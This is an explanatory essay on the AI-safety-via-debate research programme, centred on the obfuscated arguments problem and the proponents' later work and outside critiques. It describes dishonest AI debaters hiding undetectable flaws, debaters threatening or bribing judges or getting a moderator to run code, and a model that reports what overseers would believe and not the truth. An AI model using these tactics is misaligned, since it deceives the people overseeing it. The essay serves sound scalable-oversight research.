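Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best play in a debate may require more computation than the debaters can do, and Barnes and Christiano did not claim to have discovered this difficulty. They wrote that their new finding was how frequently people debating in ordinary language could create such situations, in a way that seemed hard to tell apart from honest play. If that is right, a dishonest debater can exploit this limit on a great many questions, when it might otherwise have affected only certain unusual ones.

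The experimental support for this is thin. Neither write-up reports how many debates the team ran, how often judges chose correctly or how often an obfuscated argument won. Barnes said on AXRP in April 2021 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this. She said the team had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed" them and concluded that a person could become good at producing them with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think this evidence should necessarily convince other people.

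A reader of the December post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics trees, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The test would have been informative, since a flaw that one debater can't find may be obvious to another physicist. The team's free-text debates don't add much evidence. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that obfuscation is less clearly useful in that format, because a dishonest debater already has many other ways to confuse people.

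The logic tree counts as a negative result by the standard the team set in 2019. It is a precisely stated problem, and it can be proved for debaters who can't settle the coin-toss statements. The evidence doesn't establish the other kind of negative result, which requires a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably beat trained honest debaters in front of real judges. Barnes's recruits were supposed to look for such a question and strategy, but the December post reports no such wins. The people who built the physics arguments in plain English thought these arguments behaved like the logic tree, but they hadn't shown it.

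Because the debaters were human, the experiments could understate or overstate the problem of obfuscated arguments in AI debate. People may not be naturally good at building such arguments, in which case AI debaters could be more dangerous than the experiments suggest. A stronger honest debater, however, might find flaws that the humans missed. Later experiments could have settled some of this, but Irving thought they were too underpowered to detect the problem.

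## How did the proponents change their minds?

Barnes acknowledged that the evidence from the human experiments was thin, but it still convinced her and Christiano to give up some of their hopes for debate. They said so in the same December 2020 post that described the problem.

Debate's proponents had never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano explained that they had hoped a trained model would have compact ways of thinking about problems whose human-readable version is exponentially long. The model could then translate only the piece its opponent questioned. Debate would confirm any answer backed by an argument that a person could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was too long to write out.

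They now called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater can verify with its own resources. In terms of complexity classes, debaters in P can justify trust only in conclusions in MA, whereas the earlier theorems had given PSPACE and then, with cross-examination, NEXP.

### Why the limit falls at MA

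Debate can fairly easily reach MA, the complexity class in which Arthur checks a single written proof from Merlin. A reader of the December post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, read each other's, and then quote passages that contradict each other or lack support. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But a polynomial-time debater can write only a polynomial amount of text, so the method covers only arguments short enough to write down.

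Going further depended on the opponent steering a short debate to the flaw in an argument too long to write out. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent doesn't know where the flaw is, so its choices are guesses, and Barnes pointed out on AXRP that random choices would do just as well. If coin tosses replace the opponent, only one debater is left, answering a judge who picks questions at random. A standard argument in complexity theory turns that into a Merlin–Arthur proof. A debater that runs quickly is a program of manageable size, so Merlin, the prover, can send the program to Arthur, the verifier, who can run it, toss the coins and check whether its answers hold up.

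Barnes thought the equivalence was fairly clear for arguments in which every step has to hold. But many arguments can still hold if a step fails, for instance when either of two reasons is enough to support the conclusion. She had tried to work out the proofs for such cases and more or less given up, and in April 2021 she was still not sure that she and Christiano had got all of it right. They therefore adopted the MA limit on judgement, backed by a partial proof.

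Barnes and Christiano expected some readers to dismiss the complaint about being stuck in MA as academic. They answered that a physicist is often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but can much more rarely write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes it with 90% confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. The physicist's concepts shorten the reasoning, but the physicist may trust those concepts because of years of experience, which no chain of simpler principles can replace.

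They also describe when this gap becomes dangerous. The model has learned shortcuts that let it answer the question quickly, but a dishonest debater can build an argument that the shortcuts don't help to criticize. The honest debater then needs its own argument that a layperson can follow. Every such argument may be so long and unwieldy that the model itself couldn't find an error in one. Or one may fit the model's way of thinking well enough for the model to spot any flaw, but the model can't convince the judge that it would.

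### What debate could still check

Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments as a possible "quantitative limitation" on both debate and amplification, but they did not conclude that debate was useless. They named two kinds of argument that people could still trust because a random search would be enough to find any flaws.

One kind is an argument small enough that random checking would find even a single flaw. Such an argument can still be far too long for a person to check. At one step a minute, eight hours a day, checking 100,000 steps would take about 208 working days. A training run with many thousands of debates, in which a model usually stands in for the judge, could cover that many. But the argument may still have to be small compared with the computation used for training.

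The other kind is a robust argument, one that reaches a wrong conclusion only if many of its steps are wrong. If at least 1% of the steps would have to be false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one, whether the argument has ten thousand steps or ten billion. If one false step in a million is enough to make the conclusion wrong, the same 300 checks have about a 0.03% chance of finding it.

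Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. They thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find a reason to trust what a model has learned from its training data without verifying it again in each debate. The complexity theorists who returned to debate in 2023 tried roughly the first option, and Christiano was already thinking about the second. Barnes and Christiano also wrote that machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better than human experiments for studying this. This in effect closed the programme that had begun in 2019.

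The three people most closely associated with debate then went in different directions.

| | Before the finding | After it | Next work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | August 2020: an honest debater who understands the answer and has practised should win | April 2021: debate is "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" | General safety strategy at OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | October 2018: "reasonably optimistic" that a careful judge can build up to hard questions | December 2020: debaters in P reach only MA. November 2021: amplification is still plausible, within limits | Imitative generalisation, then eliciting latent knowledge |
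| Geoffrey Irving | 2018 and 2019: hopeful, but unsure how debaters behave when they play imperfectly | July 2022: confident that models will critique themselves, less sure of the scheme around that | Language-model research at DeepMind, building towards debate |

### Barnes stops working on debate

By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, though she was still at OpenAI, in a role she described as miscellaneous safety strategy. She explained that she and Christiano had worked on debate until they were convinced enough of the limitation to move on. She added that the finding was "really not very solid" and that she would like someone to test it properly.

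Barnes's aims for debate help explain why she abandoned the research over a result she called not very solid. She told AXRP that she mostly didn't expect anyone to train AI systems with debate, and she thought Christiano felt the same. She expected the method used in practice to look more like amplification, but debate was easier to experiment on with people. To act out an amplification tree with 30 nodes, researchers need 30 people who each see only their own part, whereas a debate about the same tree needs two debaters and a judge. She reasoned that if a dishonest strategy wins at debate, amplification probably has a matching weakness.

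On this view, the rules of debate mattered mainly as a way to find out which problems were deep. Barnes and her colleagues changed the rules whenever something went wrong, and most problems went away. One didn't, and they took that as a sign that it was deep and would also affect other methods. Barnes thought Irving was more inclined than she was to believe that people would one day use something like debate itself.

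Barnes was also judging debate against a very demanding goal. She and Christiano wanted a method that would let people learn anything a model knows. If a model recommends a plan because it foresees some consequence, people should be able to learn of that consequence and train the model not to propose such plans. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by step-by-step reasoning and by generalising from data. Debate deals with step-by-step reasoning. After the finding, Barnes said, "we're going to need another piece".

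### Christiano looks for the missing piece

Christiano left OpenAI around the start of 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit research group. In *AMA* (April 2021), a question-and-answer session with readers, he said he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work, which he had long expected to return to. He would probably have gone earlier if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the alignment team. Several colleagues he liked talking to were also leaving. He did not cite a loss of faith in the work he had done at OpenAI.

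His beliefs had also changed, though he described the change as progress. When asked what work he was most proud of, he offered two candidates. One was making it practical to train AI systems from human feedback. The other was a series of theoretical steps that led from his early proposals to amplification, then to an understanding of its limits, and finally to the project he had just begun.

That project started with the kind of knowledge that debate handles worst. Suppose one debater says that arguments from energy tend to give the right answer to a certain type of physics problem, and the other says that arguments from forces do better. Each relies on a habit that worked well in training. In principle, they could debate how well each habit worked in training. One would claim that its habit worked on both halves of the training data, and the other would challenge whichever half seems wrong.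 But no efficient model stores a record of how each of its habits performed on each example. Barnes called this another computationally intractable debate, because no one can tell which half to challenge.

Imitative generalisation, which Christiano first called "learning the prior", is meant to avoid this by going through the data once and producing something that people can consult afterwards. Barnes explained it on AXRP with the example of identifying dog breeds from photographs. The only labelled photographs are in a training set, and the people available know roughly what animals are but nothing about breeds. Every husky in the training set is standing in snow, so an ordinary neural network may learn to identify huskies by the amount of white in the picture, and then fail to recognize a husky on grass.

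With imitative generalisation, the computer searches for a set of written instructions instead. People read each candidate and judge how plausible it was before anyone had looked at the data. They then follow it to label the training photographs, and the computer compares their labels with the known ones. If z is the instructions, xᵢ a photograph and yᵢ its correct label, the search looks for instructions with a high value of

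log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P(z) is people's prior judgement of the instructions, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability people assign to the correct label when they follow those instructions. "If there is snow, say husky" and "if it is grey, fluffy and looks like a wolf, say husky" may do equally well on the training photographs, but the second has a higher P(z) because people find it much more believable that a breed is defined by the animal than by the weather. People then use the winning instructions to label new photographs, and a model trains on those labels. This way, people decide how to generalise to new cases, rather than leaving it to the network's own tendencies.

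For harder subjects, the instructions would become an enormous text on physics, history and everything else in the data. Nobody could read it, so people would judge it with the help of debate or amplification. Debates could then end in a claim learned from the data, as well as in a step of logic. That might help with obfuscated arguments. If the text recorded that a certain kind of roundabout argument usually goes wrong, an honest debater who suspected an argument of that kind could cite the record. This would not make the false step easier to find, but it might give the judge a reason to distrust the whole argument.

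Barnes said she didn't think they had anything in mind that would actually work, and that Christiano was "vaguely optimistic". One possible set of instructions is "say whatever this large neural network says". It fits the training data perfectly but leaves people trusting a network they don't understand, so human judgement has to rate it below something more transparent. But writing out in prose everything that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has learned would be hopelessly inefficient. The instructions might have to be a neural network with notes that explain its parts, and finding notes that people can understand is close to the central problem of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks.

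### Did obfuscated arguments end the interest in amplification?

Amplification has its own form of the problem, in which the model can't answer some of the subquestions. Barnes explained under the December post that such a tree of subquestions has a wrong answer at the top, and that people can't always tell it from a tree with good subquestions and a right answer without unpacking the whole tree. She said she was planning a post about it. A later reader who couldn't find that post asked her whether this problem was the main reason interest in amplification seemed to have fallen so much in three years.

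The best evidence is Christiano's November 2021 reply to another newcomer, who had asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* He still thought amplification was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though nobody had fully worked it out, and he described two limits. The first was what he called inaccessible information, meaning information a model may have that people can neither check nor easily train it to report. The second was the size of the tree. He still thought a tree could be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer can do, but it now seemed that the capability of the models limits its size, just as in debate. He wrote that these issues together "motivated Imitative Generalization".

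Obfuscated arguments were part of why Christiano moved on to a new method, but he named them second, and he saw the new method as continuous with the old one. He also said he had discussed some of these limits before 2018, but hadn't known then whether they would force a fundamental change or only some adjustments. His account doesn't establish why other researchers lost interest, or even that they did. Nobody surveyed them, and the reader who asked the question assumed a decline.

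In the same reply Christiano described how he works, which helps to explain why a lightly tested problem moved him so much. He proposes a training method that would avoid catastrophe in every case he has thought of so far. Then he looks for a combination of facts about the world and about what training produces that would make it fail. If he finds one, he looks for a better method, even if nobody knows how often the failure would come up. He acknowledged that this was his own choice, and that most people care more about whether an algorithm works in practice. The logic tree with one false step in 1,024 was enough to count as a failure by his standard, though someone with the more common standard could reasonably wait for an experiment.

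By November 2021 Christiano thought it was clear that imitative generalisation, like the approaches before it, didn't handle every case, and he and his colleagues were concentrating on the hardest ones. That December the Alignment Research Center, where he was a researcher (Filan, 2021), published a long report on a new problem, eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system might know that the diamond is gone, but people can only train it on questions they can answer themselves. On those questions, a model that reports what it knows would do as well as one that reports what a person looking at the screen would believe.

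This problem arises before a debate begins, because an honest debater can't defend the truth if training has produced a model that only says what people would conclude for themselves. In the April session, Christiano had given about even odds that someone could develop an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work for aligning powerful systems. He thought most people around him were much more doubtful. He hadn't given comparable odds before the finding, so it is impossible to say whether his overall optimism fell, but he clearly became less hopeful about debate and amplification as complete solutions.

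### Irving carries on

Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led a team on scalable alignment. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (July 2022), Filan asked him what had happened to debate, and he said, "I'm still doing that stuff." He was working toward it in pieces, because his team had not yet put together long debates with several rounds.

One piece was GopherCite, a language model that supports its claims with quotations from web pages. An argument tree has to end in facts that a person can check, and common knowledge alone doesn't provide enough of them, so quotations help by adding more. Another piece used one language model to find questions that make another misbehave.

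Irving said he had changed his mind about keeping the judge silent until the end of the debate. He now thought this was obviously wrong, since people need to ask questions and say what they currently believe in case they have misunderstood. He expected the debaters to learn to invite this feedback, because a debater who thinks it is winning will want to check with the judge while it can still change course.

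He mentioned the obfuscated arguments problem only in passing, as an obstacle that Barnes and Christiano "weren't sure how to surmount". He thought it was still early and that most of the major uncertainties remained. He was "pretty confident" that future models would critique themselves, which he called debate in the most general sense, but less confident about the details of the surrounding scheme.

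Irving was thus confident in a weaker claim than the one his colleagues had given up. Models can critique themselves and catch many ordinary mistakes, yet still miss the one false step in a well-built obfuscated argument. The more ambitious aim remained an open question. He said that a model's full reasons for an answer may draw on a hundred terabytes of text, and that the task is to show a person the small part that matters most for judging the answer. He saw the main uncertainty as whether this would work with real people and real models.

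The finding was also less new to him because he had raised the underlying difficulty years earlier. He had hired Barnes at OpenAI to run the human experiments, and he saw their result as one unsolved problem among several.

He saw Christiano's new project as a complement to his own and ideally wanted to combine the two. He said that if researchers could elicit latent knowledge but had no method like debate, people could get basic information from models without being deceived, but couldn't get an explanation of an action taken for complicated reasons.

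### People who took debate up afterwards

The finding didn't discourage everyone. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had at first thought debate impractical. In January 2021, weeks after the December post, he wrote that it was probably the most exciting direction in safety research. The comparison with Go had helped persuade him, and he liked that debate was specific enough for people to run experiments on it.

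Ngo had read about the obfuscated arguments and gave several reasons not to be too discouraged. The physics puzzles were counterintuitive by design and sometimes confuse people with physics doctorates, so confusion about them is weak evidence about subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. Perhaps a leading physicist with a few weeks' practice could refute the misleading arguments. The debaters also weren't allowed to make and test predictions, and he thought doing so had let science move forward after centuries of mostly fruitless argument.

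Nobody had systematically shown the argument trees to such a physicist, so that reason was fair. It is weaker against the general construction, which needs only statements that both debaters think are as likely to be true as false. A system working at the edge of its knowledge will have many of those. Testing predictions would help most when the disputed conclusion itself has consequences that people can observe early and safely. Testing one randomly chosen step in a thousand would usually just confirm that the step is true.

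Ngo also objected to the goal. He thought Barnes and Christiano expected too much if they wanted access to everything a model knows, since even cooperative people can't put into words much of what they know. In his view, a method that reliably reached part of that knowledge would be useful, and preventing disasters requires only enough truth to detect them. This explains much of his disagreement with Barnes. Both accepted that debate would fail on some questions, but she wanted a method that covered them all, while he asked whether the failures would include the questions that matter.

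A group at New York University and Anthropic built this more modest goal into the design. In early 2023, Samuel Bowman, who worked at both, and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic drafted an agenda that kept the two debaters but dropped much of the rest of the earlier design. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes the agenda's main features. The debate is a single continuous conversation, with no argument tree and no narrowing down to one disputed point. After long training on questions with known answers, the judge weighs the entire argument. A debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. The agenda presents this last rule as a way to mitigate the obfuscated arguments problem, because the judge doesn't have to choose a winner.

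In the dilemma that Barnes and Christiano described, this means choosing soundness over completeness. Under the agenda, some questions will take an extreme amount of work to resolve, and others may be impossible. The only guarantee is that a judge can learn what the stronger debater could "fully justify". That is very close to the limit at MA, where one party writes an argument and another checks it.

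In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), a talk to other safety researchers, Bowman acknowledged that "we're stuck" if the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. He noted that the 2018 proposal had aimed at exactly such cases, but he thought theorists still had problems to solve before anyone could carry it out. Researchers would have to return to it if those cases turned out to be central to safety. When an audience member asked what would happen if both debaters missed the same error, he replied that the human has to check everything, and that a winning case would often be close to a proof. In the original design, the judge could skip most of the argument because a capable opponent had looked for the flaw. Bowman didn't want the result of any one debate to depend on the opponent's search.

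The protection depends on judges staying undecided when the arguments don't settle the question. Bowman's group tried the protocol with human debaters, many of them from the university's debating team, on questions about long stories that the judge could see only in short excerpts. After months of practice, judges were right about 84% of the time, some 10 percentage points better than when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But on 6% or 7% of the questions they confidently chose the wrong answer, although they were free to remain undecided. The debaters could read the full story, so these errors don't show whether a judge would resist an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

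Anthropic's first experiments with language models left out the rule about undecided debates. The reasons given in the comments on the update were that this was simpler and that this kind of graceful failure seems less important when the aim is good average performance and no single mistake is a disaster.

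## What had outside critics objected to, and did they foresee the problem?

Barnes, Christiano and Irving were reacting to a problem that had emerged from their own project. Other people had been writing about debate since the week after the 2018 paper came out, and several had published objections. Here, an outsider is anyone who neither wrote that paper nor worked on its follow-up experiments.

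Debate depends on four assumptions, and critics questioned all of them. The judge has to be good enough to settle the small question where a debate ends. Hard questions have to split into pieces that a person can check. Training has to produce debaters that play well, and when both sides play well, the one defending the true answer has to win. Obfuscated arguments can make this last assumption fail even if the other three hold.

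### Too few rounds

The most developed outside critique came from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of debate and looked for questions where the most persuasive answer is wrong.

In their simplest model, a world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, much as an image is a list of pixels. Both debaters see the whole list. The judge sees none of it but knows how likely each possible world is. The question asks for a number f between 0 and 1 that depends on the features, and for a yes-or-no question 1 means yes. The debaters give their answers, a₁ and a₂. Then, in each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The model leaves out lies about features, on the grounds that an opponent could point one out and the judge could check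 it. At the end the judge works out f̂, the expected value of f given the 2N features now known, and the first debater scores

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

The second debater's score is the negative of the first's. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, so each tries to move that belief towards its own answer.

Debate works if it has at least as many rounds as the question has relevant features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without help. With too few rounds, it can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether ten particular features all equal 1, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All ten are in fact 1, so the right answer is yes, but the judge initially gives this a chance of 1 in 1,024. In a five-round debate, the honest debater reveals five of the ten, while the dishonest debater reveals only irrelevant features. The judge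 ends up at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Both debaters can foresee this, so each does best by answering 3% from the start, and the debate settles on an answer that is almost completely wrong. The judge would reach 50% after nine rounds and certainty only after ten. Kovařík and Carey called such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

Debate fails differently on other questions. If the question is whether an odd number of the ten features equal 1, the judge stays at 50% until the last feature is revealed, since that one could still reverse the answer. If the judge instead expects nearly every feature to be 0 and they are all 1, each new 1 swings the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, and whoever speaks last wins. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing something that seems to refute the honest answer but has an innocent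 explanation. The honest debater needs one or more rounds to explain it, and eventually the judge runs out of patience.

Kovařík and Carey also found questions that debate handles well. When every feature is independent evidence for one side or the other, both debaters present their strongest evidence and speaking order doesn't matter. The judge's error then depends only on how unequal the two sides' unpresented evidence is. Debate also does well when some features matter much less than others. In one version, each feature can affect the answer half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. The error after N rounds is then at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how far the answer can vary between worlds. If L is 1, the error after 25 rounds is at most about 3%.

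The paper itself contains the best reply to its negative results. Debaters in its model can only reveal single features, but people in a debate make broad claims that they can be held to, such as that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear. Kovařík and Carey thought such claims were probably critical to debate's success, and they left them for later work. In the 2018 example about counting primes, broad claims allow twenty rounds to settle a question about a million numbers. The need for as many rounds as there are relevant features is therefore a serious problem for games like the one with handwritten digits, but it is little evidence of a problem for debate with recursion.

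The model also cannot represent obfuscated arguments, since its debaters see the whole world and play perfectly, and so know where every flaw is. Kovařík and Carey did briefly discuss weaker debaters under future work. They expected new types of fallacious argument, and they thought a losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose to make the outcome more random, as people do in Go. They published this a year before Barnes and Christiano described their finding, and it is the closest these early critiques came to predicting it. But a Go player who does this is behind and hoping for luck. Kovařík and Carey suggested studying unequal debaters by giving one more computing power than the other, whereas a liar using the logic tree from the December post beats an equally strong opponent.

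They also anticipated one possible remedy, a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warned that this might be harder to judge than the original question. When Barnes and Christiano published their finding, a reader made a similar suggestion, that the honest debater could open a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she doubted that an expert could justify a feeling of suspicion to a lay judge.

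### Debaters that work on the judge

A debater may be able to win the judge's verdict in ways that have nothing to do with the question. Kovařík and Carey mentioned bugs in the software that runs the debate, "bugs" in the human judge, and bribes or threats. A threat could work even if the debater couldn't carry it out, as long as the judge believed it could.

In July 2020, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen considered a debater that persuades the moderator to leave the room and run some code. *The "AI Debate" Debate* (Cohen, 2020) proposes sealing the moderator in a box and ending the debate the moment the moderator steps out. The code then can't affect who wins, so the debaters gain nothing by asking for it. Cohen thought that with a good enough box, people could look for workable debate rules once the system was running. One reply objected to this delay because the research is meant to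 find out which approaches are plausible, which depends as much on whether a method works as on whether it is safe.

This criticism concerns the judge and is unrelated to obfuscated arguments. Even if every hidden flaw in an argument could be exposed, a debater could still try to frighten the judge.

### Can people check every answer in pieces?

Debate and amplification both rely on the factored cognition hypothesis. Barnes and Christiano's cautious version is that a substantial share of what a model knows is plausibly supported by an argument, perhaps a very long one, in which people can understand each step. The name comes from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to split difficult tasks into subtasks that a person can finish in a manageable time.

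Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher outside the debate project, distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. Under the strong version, a person can take any question and either answer it correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. Under the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a suitable tree of subquestions, but the person need not be able to find it. The person only has to verify the answers at the bottom and each higher answer given the ones directly below it, and never approve a wrong answer on the basis of right ones. Amplification needs the strong version because people do the splitting, while debate needs only the weak version if the debaters are powerful enough to find the tree.

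Shah was commenting on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), an essay by Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. In it, Demski tried to make a case for debate that didn't need the hypothesis. In the comments, he objected that even the weak version is plainly false as stated. If Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of this survives, then "fish" is a correct answer to what he ate that day, but no argument of any length supports it.

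Shah agreed that debate wouldn't produce "fish". He said we should hope for the answer that nobody can know, or perhaps for a guess based on what ancient Greeks usually ate. If an opponent claimed to know more, the honest debater could challenge it to show how, and the opponent would fail. This is a reasonable defence of debate, but it narrows the hypothesis to questions that have supporting arguments. It doesn't help with a correct answer that a model has learned from data and can't justify in steps, such as the weather forecast that had already worried Irving.

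A reader of the December post raised a different doubt about checking arguments step by step. The reader wrote that people disagree most where whole worldviews conflict, and that a worldview is nearly consistent with itself. Someone who holds one wrong belief usually has others that support it, so two people with opposing worldviews will never agree that each step is valid. In a debate, this means a judge may reject a sound step because of existing beliefs.

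Rafael Harth connected the hypothesis to the debate game in a series of posts on factored cognition that ended in January 2021. In the discussion under Demski's essay, Shah credited the series with deriving the weak version of the hypothesis as the condition for honesty to be an equilibrium in a slightly unusual form of debate. But the result assumes optimal play, which again means that the debaters find whatever there is to find.

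Obfuscated arguments can cause trouble even on a question where the hypothesis is true. In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater has a checkable proof but can't find the false step in its opponent's argument. Solving that difficulty would not establish the hypothesis, because a debater with no step-by-step argument would still have nothing to say.

### Bad arguments and the replies that expose them

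Demski's own case for debate started from Stuart Armstrong's worry about human judgement. If a powerful system searches a huge number of plans for the one people would rate highest, it may pick a terrible plan whose faults people fail to notice. Even a perfect model of the raters wouldn't remove this danger, because it would make the same mistakes they do. Armstrong called the results siren worlds.

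In January 2019 Armstrong suggested the hypothesis that there is always some way to explain to people why a terrible outcome is terrible, which would make the problem manageable. He pointed out that a trustworthy debate would then avoid such outcomes, since somebody would give the explanation. Demski thought the hypothesis wasn't clearly true or false, but found it hard to see how an outcome could violate people's values if nobody could ever explain to them what was wrong with it.

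An explanation can be misleading too, so Demski added a second assumption, that every bad argument has a reply that exposes it. That reply may itself be bad, in which case another reply exposes it, and so on. He then proposed a scoring rule meant to reward honesty at every turn. The judge assesses each new statement, assuming for the moment that nobody will refute it. If a debater's reply appears to refute the opponent's statement, the debater gets one point and the opponent loses two. A debater who concedes gets nothing.

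The loss from an exposed lie has to be bigger than the gain from telling it because the debate might end at any moment. Let p be the chance that the debate ends right after a debater has answered the truth with a lie, and suppose the opponent will expose the lie if it gets another turn. If the liar lost only one point when exposed, it would gain one point and lose one with probability 1 − p, for an average gain of p, so it would always be worth trying to get the last word. If the liar loses two points, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is negative as long as the debate is more likely to continue than to end. A beaten debater then does better to concede.

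Under this rule the two debaters' scores no longer add up to zero. Kovařík had argued against changing this feature of debate in July 2020, in a passage that Demski quotes. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point it out if a confused judge means a draw, but not if it means that both debaters lose. The same concern applies to the later protocol from New York University and Anthropic in which debates can end undecided, since a penalty for undecided debates could teach debaters to hold back difficult objections.

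Shah's more basic objection was that no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable way to play if every argument, including honest ones, has some reply that convinces the judge for a while. In that case, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty for the debaters. Demski's rule might even make matters worse, because if the first debater lied, the second might concede at once rather than risk losing two points by giving an honest reply that another lie could defeat. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and admitted that he hadn't given much of an argument for his rule. Shah withdrew his earlier claim that Demski's assumptions implied factored cognition.

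Demski also acknowledged that his game could have dishonest equilibria as well as an honest one, and that he didn't know how to steer training towards the honest one. He added that if debaters did become honest, they would concede so early that they would get little practice at exposing lies. The 2018 paper had raised a similar concern that debaters might forget how to expose lies.

During the argument, Shah distinguished two assumptions: that every dishonest argument has a reply that exposes it, and that the debaters can find that reply. Obfuscated arguments are compatible with the first assumption but violate the second. In the logic tree with 1,024 final steps, there is a good reply, which is to name the one false step. Armstrong's hypothesis could be true of every bad outcome, and debate could still fail because nobody knows which explanation to give.

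Demski had written that lying would need to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and that the easiest lie was the one to worry about. Under his scoring, a liar gains on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and with the logic tree that chance is about one in a thousand. Obfuscated arguments therefore fall far short of his condition, but he doesn't mention them in the essay, which appeared six days after Barnes and Christiano had described them.

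Demski reached a similar conclusion to Barnes and Christiano about the limits of debate. He thought his version would reach only NP, where the judge checks a single opening argument and the rest of the debate is there to keep the judge from being fooled. He was unwilling to have the judge accept claims about huge computations just because the opponent hadn't refuted them. Barnes and Christiano had stopped trusting the opponent to find flaws, so they also couldn't treat a lack of refutation as good evidence for an unchecked claim, and they arrived at the closely related class MA.

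### Two plus two

One exchange under Demski's essay comes very close to an obfuscated argument. Shah had argued that an honest first debater with a finite, checkable tree always wins, because the opponent has to attack some part of the tree, which moves the debate towards a step the judge can verify. Demski replied with a debate about 2 + 2.

The honest debater says that 2 + 2 is 4 and breaks the sum into steps: 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The dishonest debater ignores these steps and argues that the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 is one less than 3, so 2 + 2 must be one less than 6. When the honest debater asks which step in the honest argument is wrong, the dishonest debater says it doesn't know. It says that the honest debater's tree might be enormous, but that some step there must be wrong because its own argument shows that the answer is 5. Then it asks the honest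 debater to find the mistake in that argument.

This is the same standoff as in the RSA-2048 debate, but the liar avoids defeat in a different way. In Demski's example, the honest debater knows that 2 + 3 is not 6. If it says so, the liar can claim that 2 + 4 is 7, then that 2 + 5 is 8, and so on forever, so the debate never reaches a step the judge can check, whereas a debate over an obfuscated argument does end at one.

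Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take only twice as much work. That deals with the endless argument about 2 + 2, since the honest debater's tree of arguments ends and the other doesn't. It would fail against an obfuscated argument, because the judge would follow one path down each tree and nearly always find a true step at the bottom of both.

### Inside and outside criticism compared

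Barnes and Christiano described this failure more specifically than the outside critics did. They showed how to build the misleading argument, calculated how rarely an honest debater would find the flaw, and gave a new estimate of what debate could reach. Kovařík and Carey were just as exact, but about debates with too few rounds. Armstrong, Cohen and Demski identified real weaknesses but did not show how a liar could exploit a debater's limited computing power.

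It is harder to say who saw the problem first. Irving and others had raised the general difficulty years before the finding, but the document that Barnes and Christiano's post links to for this is private. Outsiders could have known about it only from public statements, such as the 2018 paper's doubts about imperfect play and Irving's black swan example. Kovařík and Carey's comment about players who complicate a game on purpose also dates from 2019, the year Barnes got stuck in her debate about the squirting pipes. By then, both insiders and outside critics had identified parts of the problem, and the team that ran the debates combined them.

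Three critiques came too late to count as predictions. According to *Debate (AI safety technique)*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, Marius Hobbhahn's *The limits of AI safety via debate* appeared in May 2022, more than sixteen months after the finding. John Wentworth's *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* followed in August. Charlie Steiner wrote in the title of a December post that debate doesn't solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system a training goal that matches what people want.

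Outside criticism seems to have done little to change the proponents' minds. Barnes and Christiano thanked Richard Ngo and Evan Hubinger, neither of whom had worked on the experiments, for conversations and comments on drafts. But they presented the finding as the result of their own debates, and their post discusses none of the outside critiques.

Running the debates gave the team a clear advantage because it had already dealt with easier failures. By the end of 2019 it had seen debaters dodge questions or try to keep a debate going forever, and it had changed the rules to stop them. Outsiders couldn't read those rules until February 2020, after Kovařík and Carey's paper had come out. At the end of 2020, Demski was still arguing about the free-form debates of the 2018 paper while Shah had the newer rules in mind, and Demski thought this explained many of their misunderstandings. Several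 of the outsiders' objections, including stalling and the fight for the last word, concerned problems the team had at least partly fixed. The hidden flaw remained after those fixes, so the team was better placed to notice it.

An outsider could have drawn the logic tree with just pencil and paper in 2018, though. Only experiments could show how often a skilled liar can do the same thing in ordinary language in front of a real judge, and the team did not publish such a count.

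## What can debate prove when the debaters have limited computing power?

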